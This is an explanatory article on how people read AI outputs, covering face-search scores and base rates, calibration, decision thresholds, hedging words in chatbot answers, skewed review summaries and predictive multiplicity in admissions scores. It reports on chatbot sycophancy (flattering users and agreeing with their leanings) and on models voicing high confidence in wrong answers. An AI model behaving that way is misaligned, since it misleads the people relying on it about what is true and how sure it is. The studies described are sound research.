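# How people read AI outputs, and what goes wrong when they misread them

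## What does a reader have to add to a machine's output?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort medical images, score loan applicants, search police photographs for a face and write answers to questions. Some act on their own results, as when a bank's software blocks a card, but more often the result goes to a person. Whatever the system hands over is its *output*. The *reading* is the step in which a person decides what the output means and what, if anything, to do about it.

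Engineers and psychologists studied how people interpret machine outputs long before present AI systems existed, in people who relied on autopilots, alarms and weather forecasts. AI has made interpreting outputs more common and in some ways harder, because a score may be on a scale that only one vendor uses, and a chatbot's false statements look like its true ones. People sometimes act on wrong outputs and sometimes reject correct ones.

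### From data to action

The chain runs from data to model, output, reading, decision and action. British police searches for unknown faces, which number more than 25,000 a month, go through every step. The data are photographs that officers took of people on arrest. The model is an algorithm that developers trained beforehand to compare faces. When police give it a still from a security camera, its output is a list of the most similar photographs. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a specially trained operator then looks over the results and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it and considers the other evidence. Two people therefore read the output before anyone decides. The action that follows may be a visit, an arrest or nothing.

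However accurate a model is, someone still has to decide what to do with its output. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) writes the cost of a decision as C(h, d), where h is the true state of the case and d is the action someone takes, and adds that the set of possible states and the set of possible decisions can differ. In a face search there are two states, since the photograph either shows the wanted person or does not, but the officer has more than two options, including asking for a better image. The model's output gives information about h, but a person has to set the values of C by judging how bad it is to question an innocent person or to lose a lead. This is true even when software blocks a bank card automatically, because someone at the bank set the costs in advance and wrote them into a rule. The bank therefore decided how to read the outputs once, for all customers, before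 the model produced any.

Educational testing reached a similar position by a different route. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the modern view in that field, that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The argument for using a score is a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, from the score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. Each inference needs its own evidence. A model that does well on a benchmark of chest scans has evidence for the first inference and perhaps the second, but a hospital that buys it is relying on the third, that the model will also perform well in practice.

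### What different outputs leave open

A reader can ask what quantity an output expresses, which population that quantity describes, what the system compared the case with, and what to do next. Some outputs include more of this information than others, but none includes what to do next.

A bare score looks exact but can be the hardest output to interpret. Grother, who has long run face-recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a slide of a search that returns eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. The 3.142 is not a percentage, and nobody could tell from the number alone whether it is high. NIST warns that each algorithm has its own scale, so scores can't be compared across algorithms, and that larger databases tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who resemble the person being searched for.

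Two tests for the British police show that face-matching algorithms can score on very different scales. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec algorithm then in use on the Police National Database, for which the thresholds of interest are 0.8 and 0.9. In the same laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), they lie between 3052 and 3981. A Cognitec score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the match is correct. At a threshold of 0.9, none of the 3,914 test searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate. At 0.8, such searches returned false candidates 0.04% of the time for white subjects and 5.5% of the time for Black subjects.

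Readers of a probability often have to supply its reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that at least a trace of rain falls on 30% of days like tomorrow. Two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, but the most popular answer in each of the four European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Some people in every city thought it would rain in 30% of the region. The paper also describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. An AI risk score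 of 30% is similarly incomplete until somebody adds who the comparable people are and what period the score covers.

A face search, whether it returns one match or a ranked list, only compares the photograph with people in the database. If the policy is to review the top eight, Grother's search returns eight faces whether or not the wanted person is among them; with a cut-off of 3.0, it returns one. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, stress that an investigator cannot know beforehand whether the person is in the database, and that if the person is not, every candidate is false. They ran each search through ten copies of one face matcher that differed only in their starting weights before training. When the person was in the database and the photograph was good, the ten copies almost always ranked the same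 face first. When the person was absent, the copies ranked an average of about four different people first. Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which is called *predictive multiplicity*, so the name at the top of a list may depend on which copy the vendor shipped.

A label such as "fraud" or "benign" usually comes from applying a cutoff to a score, often 0.5, so cases scoring 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a reader needs only two more statistics to use a label as evidence: how often the model is right when it gives the positive label, and how often it is right when it gives the negative one.

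Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, usually give no number for how sure a reader should be of their text. The reader has to judge that from the wording, although words such as "likely" have no fixed value. Nothing in the text marks a *hallucination*, a false statement that a language model produces in the same way as true ones. Text also hides the underlying data. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard of factory data or an LLM-based chat interface. The chat users reported less mental effort and finished the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks grew more complex. Neither group was consistently more accurate, and the participants did not prefer the chat as a sole basis for later decisions. That caution seems sensible, because a dashboard shows the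 figures side by side for people to compare, whereas the LLM has already selected what goes into a chat answer.

An explanation is an output about another output, such as a heat map over a scan, a list of factors behind a credit score, or the *reasoning text* that some models write step by step before their answer. The explanation alone doesn't establish what the answer was really based on. Even an accurate explanation wouldn't give the probability that the answer is right.

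### Calibration

A probability is a safe guide to action only if it agrees with what happens. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the standard definition. A model is *calibrated* when, among the cases to which it assigns a probability s, the thing in question is present in a fraction s of them:

P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the thing it predicts is really there. Of the emails that a calibrated filter marks as 70% likely to be spam, 70% are spam. The survey reproduces a table from 1920 that checks 123 rain forecasts in this way. On the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40 and 49%, it rained on 8, or 53%, so the forecasts in that range were a little low. A single day could not have shown this, because rain on one day is compatible with almost any forecast. For the same reason, a reader who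 judges a model by its last answer is not testing its calibration.

Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A model that is calibrated on one hospital's patients may also be badly off on sicker patients at another. And many machine-learning methods produce overconfident models unless their developers take special steps, as Silva Filho and colleagues note, so a reader has no reason to assume that a number is a calibrated probability just because it lies between 0 and 1.

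### When to act

Suppose that the probability p is sound. Acting on the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C(false alarm). Leaving the case alone is a mistake with probability p, and costs C(miss). Acting is the cheaper course on average when (1 − p) × C(false alarm) is smaller than p × C(miss), which rearranges to:

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, the score above which a person or an organisation acts. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. In the reverse case it is 4/5, or 0.8. A doctor considering a cheap repeat test might use the first threshold, and a surgeon considering a risky operation the second. If both are given a calibrated score of 0.5, the doctor orders the test and the surgeon holds off, and both have read the output correctly.

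*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), which takes the rule from a 2001 paper by Elkan, shows that the familiar cut-off of 0.5 is the best threshold when the two kinds of error are equally bad and the two kinds of success equally good, which is a strong assumption to make by default. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) shows that if a person has only the model's number to go on, and that number is calibrated, no strategy has a lower expected loss than treating it as the true probability and applying the rule. Someone with other information, such as a patient's history that the model never received, should adjust p before applying the rule.

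The formula assumes that there are only two possible actions and that correct decisions do no harm, though even a necessary operation has risks. When correct decisions can also do harm, the comparison has to use the differences in harm between outcomes. The formula also doesn't account for who is harmed. In a police search, a lost lead harms the force's work, but much of the harm from a false lead falls on someone outside the force.

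That conflict arose in Britain over the threshold for suggesting a match. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that searches on the Police National Database more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. With the same algorithm, this greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the higher threshold was gone by the following month. The percentages don't show who was right, because they don't measure how many of the lost matches were the person sought. The same issue arises on a smaller scale with live cameras. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork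 policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that some police systems use a threshold of 0.6, while the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64.

### Base rates and a face search

The rule needs p, which a reader can't get from a match alone. The reader also needs the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined, before anyone sees the output. Even a calibrated score depends on the base rate. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a model whose developers trained it on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If people then use it where positives outnumber negatives four to one, the right cut-off on its score drops from 0.5 to 0.2, even though each kind of error does as much harm as before.

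The effect is strongest when the thing sought is very rare. Suppose a matcher searches a database of a million photographs, each of a different person. It wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, and it finds the wanted person 95% of the time when they are in the database. Each search makes a million comparisons, so it returns about 10 wrong people (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000). If the wanted person is in the database, it also returns an average of 0.95 correct matches, so about 9% of all the matches from such searches are correct (0.95 ÷ 10.95).

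The matcher is working correctly here. Before the search, any one photograph had odds of about one to a million of showing the right person. A match multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.00001, or 95,000, so the odds that the match is right are roughly one to ten. A reader would be wrong to take the matcher's error rate, one in 100,000, as the chance that this match is wrong.

This calculation rests on several assumptions. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the usual model, which treats a search of N photographs as N separate comparisons. If the false match rate is the same throughout, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − rate)^N, which exceeds 99.99% for the numbers above. (The common shortcut, N times the rate, works only when the product is far below 1. Here it gives 10, which is the expected number of false candidates, not a probability.) Most search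 algorithms do make separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not, and some of these adjust their scores so that a larger database produces no more false alarms. Real rates also vary with the sex, age and origin of the people compared. Finally, the 9% applies to a match picked without regard to its rank or score, and the strongest candidate on the list is more likely to be correct than the tenth.

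The largest assumption is that the wanted person is in the database. The next table relaxes this assumption and adds a matcher that produces one hundredth as many false matches.

| Chance that the person is in the database | Share of matches that are right, at 1 false match per 100,000 comparisons | The same, at 1 per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 8.7% | 90% |
| One in two | 4.5% | 83% |
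| One in ten | 0.9% | 49% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A better matcher transforms the top row and does nothing for the bottom one. An investigator usually does not know which row applies.

On good photographs, current algorithms do much better than the first column. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Idemia algorithm, meant for a new Home Office service, on a database of about 180,000 photographs and found a range of thresholds that produced no errors. Within that range, every search for a person in the database returned the right face first, and no search for an absent person returned anybody. The faces in that test had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Pangelinan and colleagues blurred and shrank police mugshots to imitate surveillance footage, leaving about five pixels between the eyes in the worst condition. A threshold set on good images was then useless, because it rejected more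 than 98% of the people who were in the database along with nearly everyone who was not.

Their remedy was to count a person as being in the database only if all ten matchers ranked the same face first. In the worst condition, when the person was in the database and all ten agreed, the face was the right one at least 97% of the time, but the matchers agreed on fewer than half of the people who were in the database. Even with good photographs of people who were *not* in the database, all ten ranked the same wrong person first in roughly 6 to 8% of searches. The matchers have the same design and training set, so they can make the same mistake.

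Adding people to a database can make single matches more common but less trustworthy. *Forensic identification* (2012) analyzes a model in which people who are more likely to be the offender are also more likely to be in the database. With the original database, about 21% of searches give a single match, and that match is the offender 96% of the time. Single matches can become less reliable as the database grows because the people added are less likely to be guilty and each of them could match by coincidence.

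Other evidence can raise a match above its 9%, but it has to be independent of the search. A witness's recognition of the photograph is less independent than it seems. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) built line-ups in which the "suspect" was an innocent man, the closest match to the real target in a set of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. Larger sets made participants more likely to pick the innocent man, and more confident when they did. A search through more faces finds a closer lookalike, and the resemblance that produced the false match also misleads the witness. The experiment used only a handful of target faces, all of adult Black men, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Several wrongful arrests in the United States followed a search and a line-up of this kind.

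### Wrong outputs believed, right outputs lost

People *over-rely* on an output when they accept it even though it is wrong, and *under-rely* when they reject or discount one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the terms this way and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system may get good results without relying on it appropriately. One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated aid gives without checking it against other available evidence.

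Excessive reliance is hard to measure, and Figliè and colleagues list several definitions in current use. Under one, reliance is excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. Under another, it is excessive when they accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. If a system is right 80% of the time and a reader accepts 75% of its right suggestions and 75% of its wrong ones, the reliance is not excessive under either definition. Yet the reader has accepted three-quarters of the errors and rejected a quarter of the correct answers, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone reads the system's output.

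The terms for relying on a machine too much or too little come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, meaning over-reliance, and its disuse, which they traced to false alarms, often caused by ignoring the base rate when setting the alarm. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See examined trust as the attitude behind this behaviour and called it "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Trust can be calibrated in this sense even when a model's probabilities are not, as long as the person trusts the model as little as it deserves.

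Over-reliance and under-reliance both depend on whether the output was right or wrong. A separate fault is that the same output can lead to different decisions depending on who reads it. Some disagreement is proper, as with the doctor and the surgeon at 0.5, because their mistakes have different consequences. Where the consequences and the other evidence are the same, the outcome for a patient or a suspect depends on who was on shift. An average accuracy figure can hide this, because one reader's false alarms and another's misses may leave the total unchanged. Readers can also disagree about what an output means and still make similar decisions. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people at what probability of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 55.9% among those who understood the forecast as a share of days, 53.5% among those who took it as a share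 of the time, and 50.6% among those who took it as a share of the region.

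## What in a chatbot's wording misleads the reader?

A chatbot's answer usually comes without a numerical estimate of confidence, so readers judge how far to trust it by its hedging, detail, length and how neatly its reasons follow one another. These are fair clues with a human writer, because someone who knows little about kidney disease would struggle to write three well-organised paragraphs about it and would risk embarrassment by sounding sure. A language model can produce three such paragraphs as easily when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Readers still use these clues with chatbots, even though they may have little to do with accuracy.

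### Words for probability

In a 1982 study, Beyth-Marom asked people what probability "likely" stands for, and the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines that study with three other sources in a table of the average probability people attach to each of 115 expressions. The number of ratings behind each average ranges from 27 for "reasonable chance" to 2,663 for "possible".

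They then compared the words in chatbots' answers with how often the answers were right. They told each model to answer questions and to work phrases from the list into its answers, then recorded which phrases appeared and marked each answer right or wrong. Every phrase gets an adjustable value between 0 and 1, and the confidence c of an answer is the average value of the phrases in it. A computer searches for the values that make the following penalty as small as possible on average, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

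−z log(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

The penalty is close to zero for a confident, correct answer and grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. If a phrase always appeared alone, its best value would be the share of answers containing it that were right. A second term keeps the values of similarly worded phrases close together, so that common phrases help determine the values of rare ones.

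A fitted value therefore shows how often a model was right when it used a phrase. The next table compares people's averages with the fitted values for two older OpenAI models.

| Phrase | People's average | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, science questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 92% | 68% | 88% | – |
| very likely | 85% | 36% | – | – |
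| likely | 66% | 0% | – | 99.7% |
| I think | 63% | 71% | 72% | 91% |
| not completely confident | 60% | – | 76% | 0.3% |

(The human figure in the last row is for "I'm not completely confident, but I think it's".)

On these figures, a reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" to mean 85% would have been far too trusting. But the individual values are too noisy for translating words into probabilities. "Likely" has a value of 0% in one column and 99.7% in another, and GPT-4o has the same value for "very likely", "because" and "can", which suggests the procedure had few examples of any of them.

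Taken together, the fitted values do carry information. Duan and colleagues measure this by the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The human values beat guessing in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, so people's ordinary understanding of the words usually helps somewhat. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the human values scored 0.41. Someone who read its phrases as people normally do would have been slightly more confident in the wrong answers. With fitted values the score rose to about 0.6, and on the science questions it reached 0.70.

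Duan and colleagues also report that models often attach much less uncertainty to words like "possible" than people do, but none of their tables gives a fitted value for "possible". Asking models directly gives clearer evidence. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, ten times each, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people. For "possible", the models averaged about 51 and people about 37. The human average combines two readings, because some people take the word to mean "barely conceivable" and answer near 0, while others answer near 50. The human average is 46 in the table of 115 expressions, so two large compilations of human answers differ by nine points on this word.

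The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave higher numbers for the words in between. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore think them less probable than the model's own number for the word implies. Petridis and colleagues found that the excess was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance and they call it suggestive. The models rated the words on their own, so their numbers don't establish what probability, if any, a word reflects in an answer about side effects.

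For some models, there may be hardly any consistent link between a word and the number it stands for. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and later asked for the number that fitted the word. GPT-5.5 gave a number within 4.5 points of the original on average. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, missed by nearly 28 points on average, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

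### The confidence that readers infer

A language model produces some information about its own reliability, but readers don't normally see it. At each step the model computes probabilities for what to write next. When it picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the probability it gave to B measures its internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the answers. Participants saw multiple-choice and short-answer questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. When they read the models' default explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy.

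In UC Irvine's (2025) account of the study, Steyvers describes two separate faults. The *calibration gap* is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence in them. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right, with an average internal confidence of 85% on the right answers and 35% on the wrong ones, and a reader gives every answer an 85% chance of being right. The model's confidence averages 70%, so the reader is 15 points too trusting. The reader also can't tell which answers to check, although the model's confidence figures would identify most of the wrong ones. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes might lower the reader's confidence to 70% on every answer, which would close the calibration gap but leave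 the discrimination gap unchanged.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In another experiment, they matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using hedges when it was low and firm language when it was high. This brought readers' confidence closer to the model's and helped them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers had been relying on the wording, but the default explanations contained little information about how confident the model was.

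A model's own statement of how sure it is may be worthless. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had small models judge whether news items were true and tag each verdict with high or low confidence. Each true item had a falsified twin. Llama 3 8B tagged at least 98% of its verdicts as high confidence, but it judged both items in a pair correctly only 18 or 19% of the time. Tossing a coin for each item would have got both right 25% of the time. A reader who saw only the tags would have had no hint that anything was wrong. Llama 3 8B is old and small, and the task was hard because half of the test used news from after the model's training ended. Larger models may do better.

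Confident wording can hide an unstable answer. Duan and colleagues gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 a medical exam question about a man with stomach pain, weight loss and swollen ankles, with four possible causes to choose from. They asked it five times without any instruction about hedging. It named a hormone-secreting tumour three times, the correct cause once, and once an autoimmune disease that was not among the options. Such varied answers are a sign of trouble, and anyone can check for them by asking again. When the researchers told the model to express its uncertainty, it wrote that it was "fairly confident" and that the cause was "most likely" the autoimmune disease.

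### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because of what it leaves out and how it describes the rest. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such changes affect what people say they would buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original customer reviews or LLM summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%, though the university describes it as "32% more likely". ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants chose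 between two makers of the same kind of product, and would pay 4.5% more for the one whose summary was more positive than its review.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the choice of summaries. The researchers picked examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, so the experiment measures how a badly skewed summary can change a stated intention to buy, not how an average summary affects actual purchases.

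Summaries of reviews don't generally lean positive either, although the university's account implies that they do. In the preliminary version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6 to 7% of the summaries from three of the models and 21% of those from Microsoft's small Phi-3. Counting all changes, the first three models made between 6.5 and 8% of summaries more favourable than the review and between 7 and 8% less favourable. Phi-3 made 11% more favourable and 24% less. In summaries of 1,000 news interviews, most of the changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. A shopper who relies on review summaries from the first three models could therefore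 be about as likely to miss a good product as to buy a bad one.

The published paper reports an average rate of changed sentiment of 26% across a larger set of models. Newer models in that set did no better. During peer review, Alessa and colleagues reported rates above 40% on the news interviews for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

How much of this is distortion depends on the labels. One of the peer reviewers objected that the method gives each text a single label, though many texts mix good and bad points. This happens in the paper's own example, where a customer praises a Samsung tablet at some length, then complains about the storage, speakers and battery, and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary keeps both the praise and the decision to return the tablet, and a shopper could reasonably find that it shows what the customer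 thought more clearly than the review does. Some of the 26% must be harmless changes like this one, and the labels don't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

A summary of many reviews can also mislead readers regardless of its tone. In *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that summarising software looks for themes that recur across reviews, and that fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do, so the fakes influence the summary more than their number justifies. Someone who scrolled through the reviews might notice the repeated phrases and grow suspicious, but in the summary the repetition looks like consensus.

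### Agreement with the user

When a reader has told a chatbot which way they are leaning, the chatbot may select what it says to match. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, and many researchers have feared that it pushes people further towards what they already wanted to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, such as sharing $3 with a stranger, investing in a stock fund and estimating a tax bill. For each of ten decisions, participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat of a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbot ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, also chosen at random.

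The relevant measure is the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy entrenches people, a chat should widen that gap.

Chats with the ordinary chatbot brought the two groups closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was sycophantic and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not drive the groups further apart than they were with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that AI advice would push the groups apart. Economists and computer scientists were about equally wrong.

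A likely reason is that even slanted advice contains information. More than a third of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and some were probably new to the user. The groups moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and when it stated more facts. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats made people somewhat more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann add that users seem to expect a chatbot to take their side and to discount its advice accordingly. Someone who discounts it by the right amount is misled only when the chatbot flatters them more than they are used to. This would explain why the extra sycophancy mattered. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than those who used it less, although we can't tell from a survey of habits whether experience was the cause.

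The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, and the range of tasks makes it hard to dismiss as a special case. It is weaker evidence about the conversations that worry people most. The experimenters set small decisions, and the chatbot had the facts of each one. In a quarrel with a partner, the user cares far more about being right, and the chatbot gets only one side's account. Conlon and Schwardmann discuss an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues on such conflicts, in which a sycophantic chatbot left people less willing to make amends than one that pushed back. That experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none. People who moved away from their first inclination also didn't necessarily decide better. Questions of taste or morals had no correct answer to check against, and the chats made people more confident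 on those too.

### Where the coherence comes from

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, traced the problem to how people understand language. A listener works out what a speaker is trying to convey, using assumptions about what the speaker knows and what the two of them have in common. People do this automatically with any fluent text. They argued that a language model has learned which forms of words tend to go together, but has no intention to convey anything and no picture of the reader. If they are right, the reader supplies the text's coherence and the impression that somebody meant it.

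A chatbot's wording can mislead readers because they tend to interpret it as they would a person's. Suppose a man of eighty asks about recovery and gets the reply "Recovery usually takes six weeks." If a doctor said this, he would assume that she had considered his age and would have mentioned it if it changed the answer. He is likely to assume the same of a chatbot, though nothing in the sentence shows that his age affected the answer.

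The claim about models is easier to dispute than the claim about readers. Developers have since trained models on images and on feedback about whether their answers are correct, so "forms of words" describes today's systems less well than those of 2021. The claim about readers still holds, because people fill in the unstated parts of a text whatever produced it.

A reader who accepts the whole argument can still learn from what a chatbot writes. A thermometer has no intention to inform anybody, but its readings are evidence of the temperature because they vary with it and somebody has checked that they do. Similarly, if a chatbot is right on 95% of questions of a certain kind, its answer to another question of that kind is strong evidence, wherever the coherence comes from. Duan and colleagues try to provide this kind of evidence with their fitted values, which are based only on how often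 answers containing a phrase such as "I think" turn out to be right, without assuming anything about what a model means by it.

This reply seems correct, but it relies on a record of past answers rather than on the wording alone, and that record has to match the case. Values that Duan and colleagues fitted to one model's science answers still worked moderately well on other models' answers to the same kind of question, with scores between 0.60 and 0.72. But a single model's answers containing "not completely confident" were mostly right in science and almost all wrong in medicine. The record also has to be large. Values fitted to 100 checked answers scored about 0.52, barely better than guessing, and it took 500 answers to reach 0.60. Few people who use a chatbot have checked that many of its answers.

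## Do two people given the same output reach the same decision?

A defendant in an American bail court gets one judge and often one risk score. A different judge might have set different bail on the same score, and a different model, no less accurate, might have produced a different score. Researchers can measure how much a decision depends on which judge reads the score by showing several people the same output and comparing their decisions. They can also keep the case the same, swap the model, and check whether the decision changes.

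Reducing the effect of which judge hears a case can increase the effect of accidents in making the model, and vice versa. If every judge followed the score exactly, it would not matter which judge heard a case, but every accident in making the model would affect defendants. If every judge ignored the score, those accidents would affect no one, and the choice of judge would matter as much as it did before the court had a score.

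### Two models, one applicant

Predictive multiplicity, or disagreement between equally accurate models, arises because accuracy measures how many people a model gets wrong, regardless of who they are. Suppose two models sort the same 100 applicants into "admit" and "reject", and each gets 10 wrong. They agree about everybody if they get the same 10 wrong, but disagree about 20 people if their errors don't overlap. Both are 90% accurate either way. Which of these happens can depend on factors unrelated to the applicants, such as which years of data the developers used or, as with the ten face matchers that Pangelinan and colleagues compared, the random starting weights.

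Whether it affects the applicant depends on the person who reads the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, define *algorithmic sensitivity* as the average change in the decision when readers see the more favourable of two scores for the same person:

AS = E[Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)]

Y is 1 if the decision favors the person and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over people. If 40% of applicants get in when officers see the higher score and 30% when they see the lower one, AS is 0.10, or ten percentage points. The definition doesn't require a correct answer, so it suits college admissions, where nobody can check afterwards whether the college admitted the right students.

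Deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants would be unfair to those applicants, so Lee and colleagues relied on predictive multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models give different predictions for the same person. At a highly selective American university, they built two models to predict who would get in, using the same method and the same kinds of information. One was trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on the previous two years'. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from an earlier admissions round, the models ranked the admitted one higher 87% and 88% of the time. Each model gave applicants a decile from 1 to 10, and the two deciles differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle. Officers saw one model's decile, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

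| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when they saw the lower score | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | about 4.4% | about 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

The 95% interval around the combined estimate runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the decisions hardly depended on which score the officers saw. That seems right for the university's decisions as a whole, but the result is less reassuring for a single applicant. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of the interval would raise an applicant's chance from roughly 4% to 5%, an increase of about a quarter.

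Other results in the experiment suggest a small effect. If officers relied on the score, a gap of five deciles should have mattered more than a gap of one, but the estimates for larger gaps varied erratically. At five deciles, the higher score seemed to help by 3.8 points when it came from Model 1 and to hurt by 4.7 points when it came from Model 2. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a real prospect of admission, the estimate was −0.5 points.

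The experiment can't establish why. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have taken them seriously but treated a difference of a decile or two as noise. The models predict this university's own past decisions, so high scores would go with admission even if no officer ever looked at them. The steady rise in admission rates with the displayed decile therefore doesn't support Lee and colleagues' claim that the scores are consequential.

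The university also limited how the score could affect applicants. It presented the decile as a rough guide to which applications to read early or look at twice, and it did not use a cut-off to admit or remove anyone. The readers were experienced, and they had recommendation letters that neither model used. The two models shared a year of training data, so models that differ more might have more effect. Lee and colleagues expect different results where a score is closely tied to the decision, and American courts provide examples.

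### When a score comes with advice

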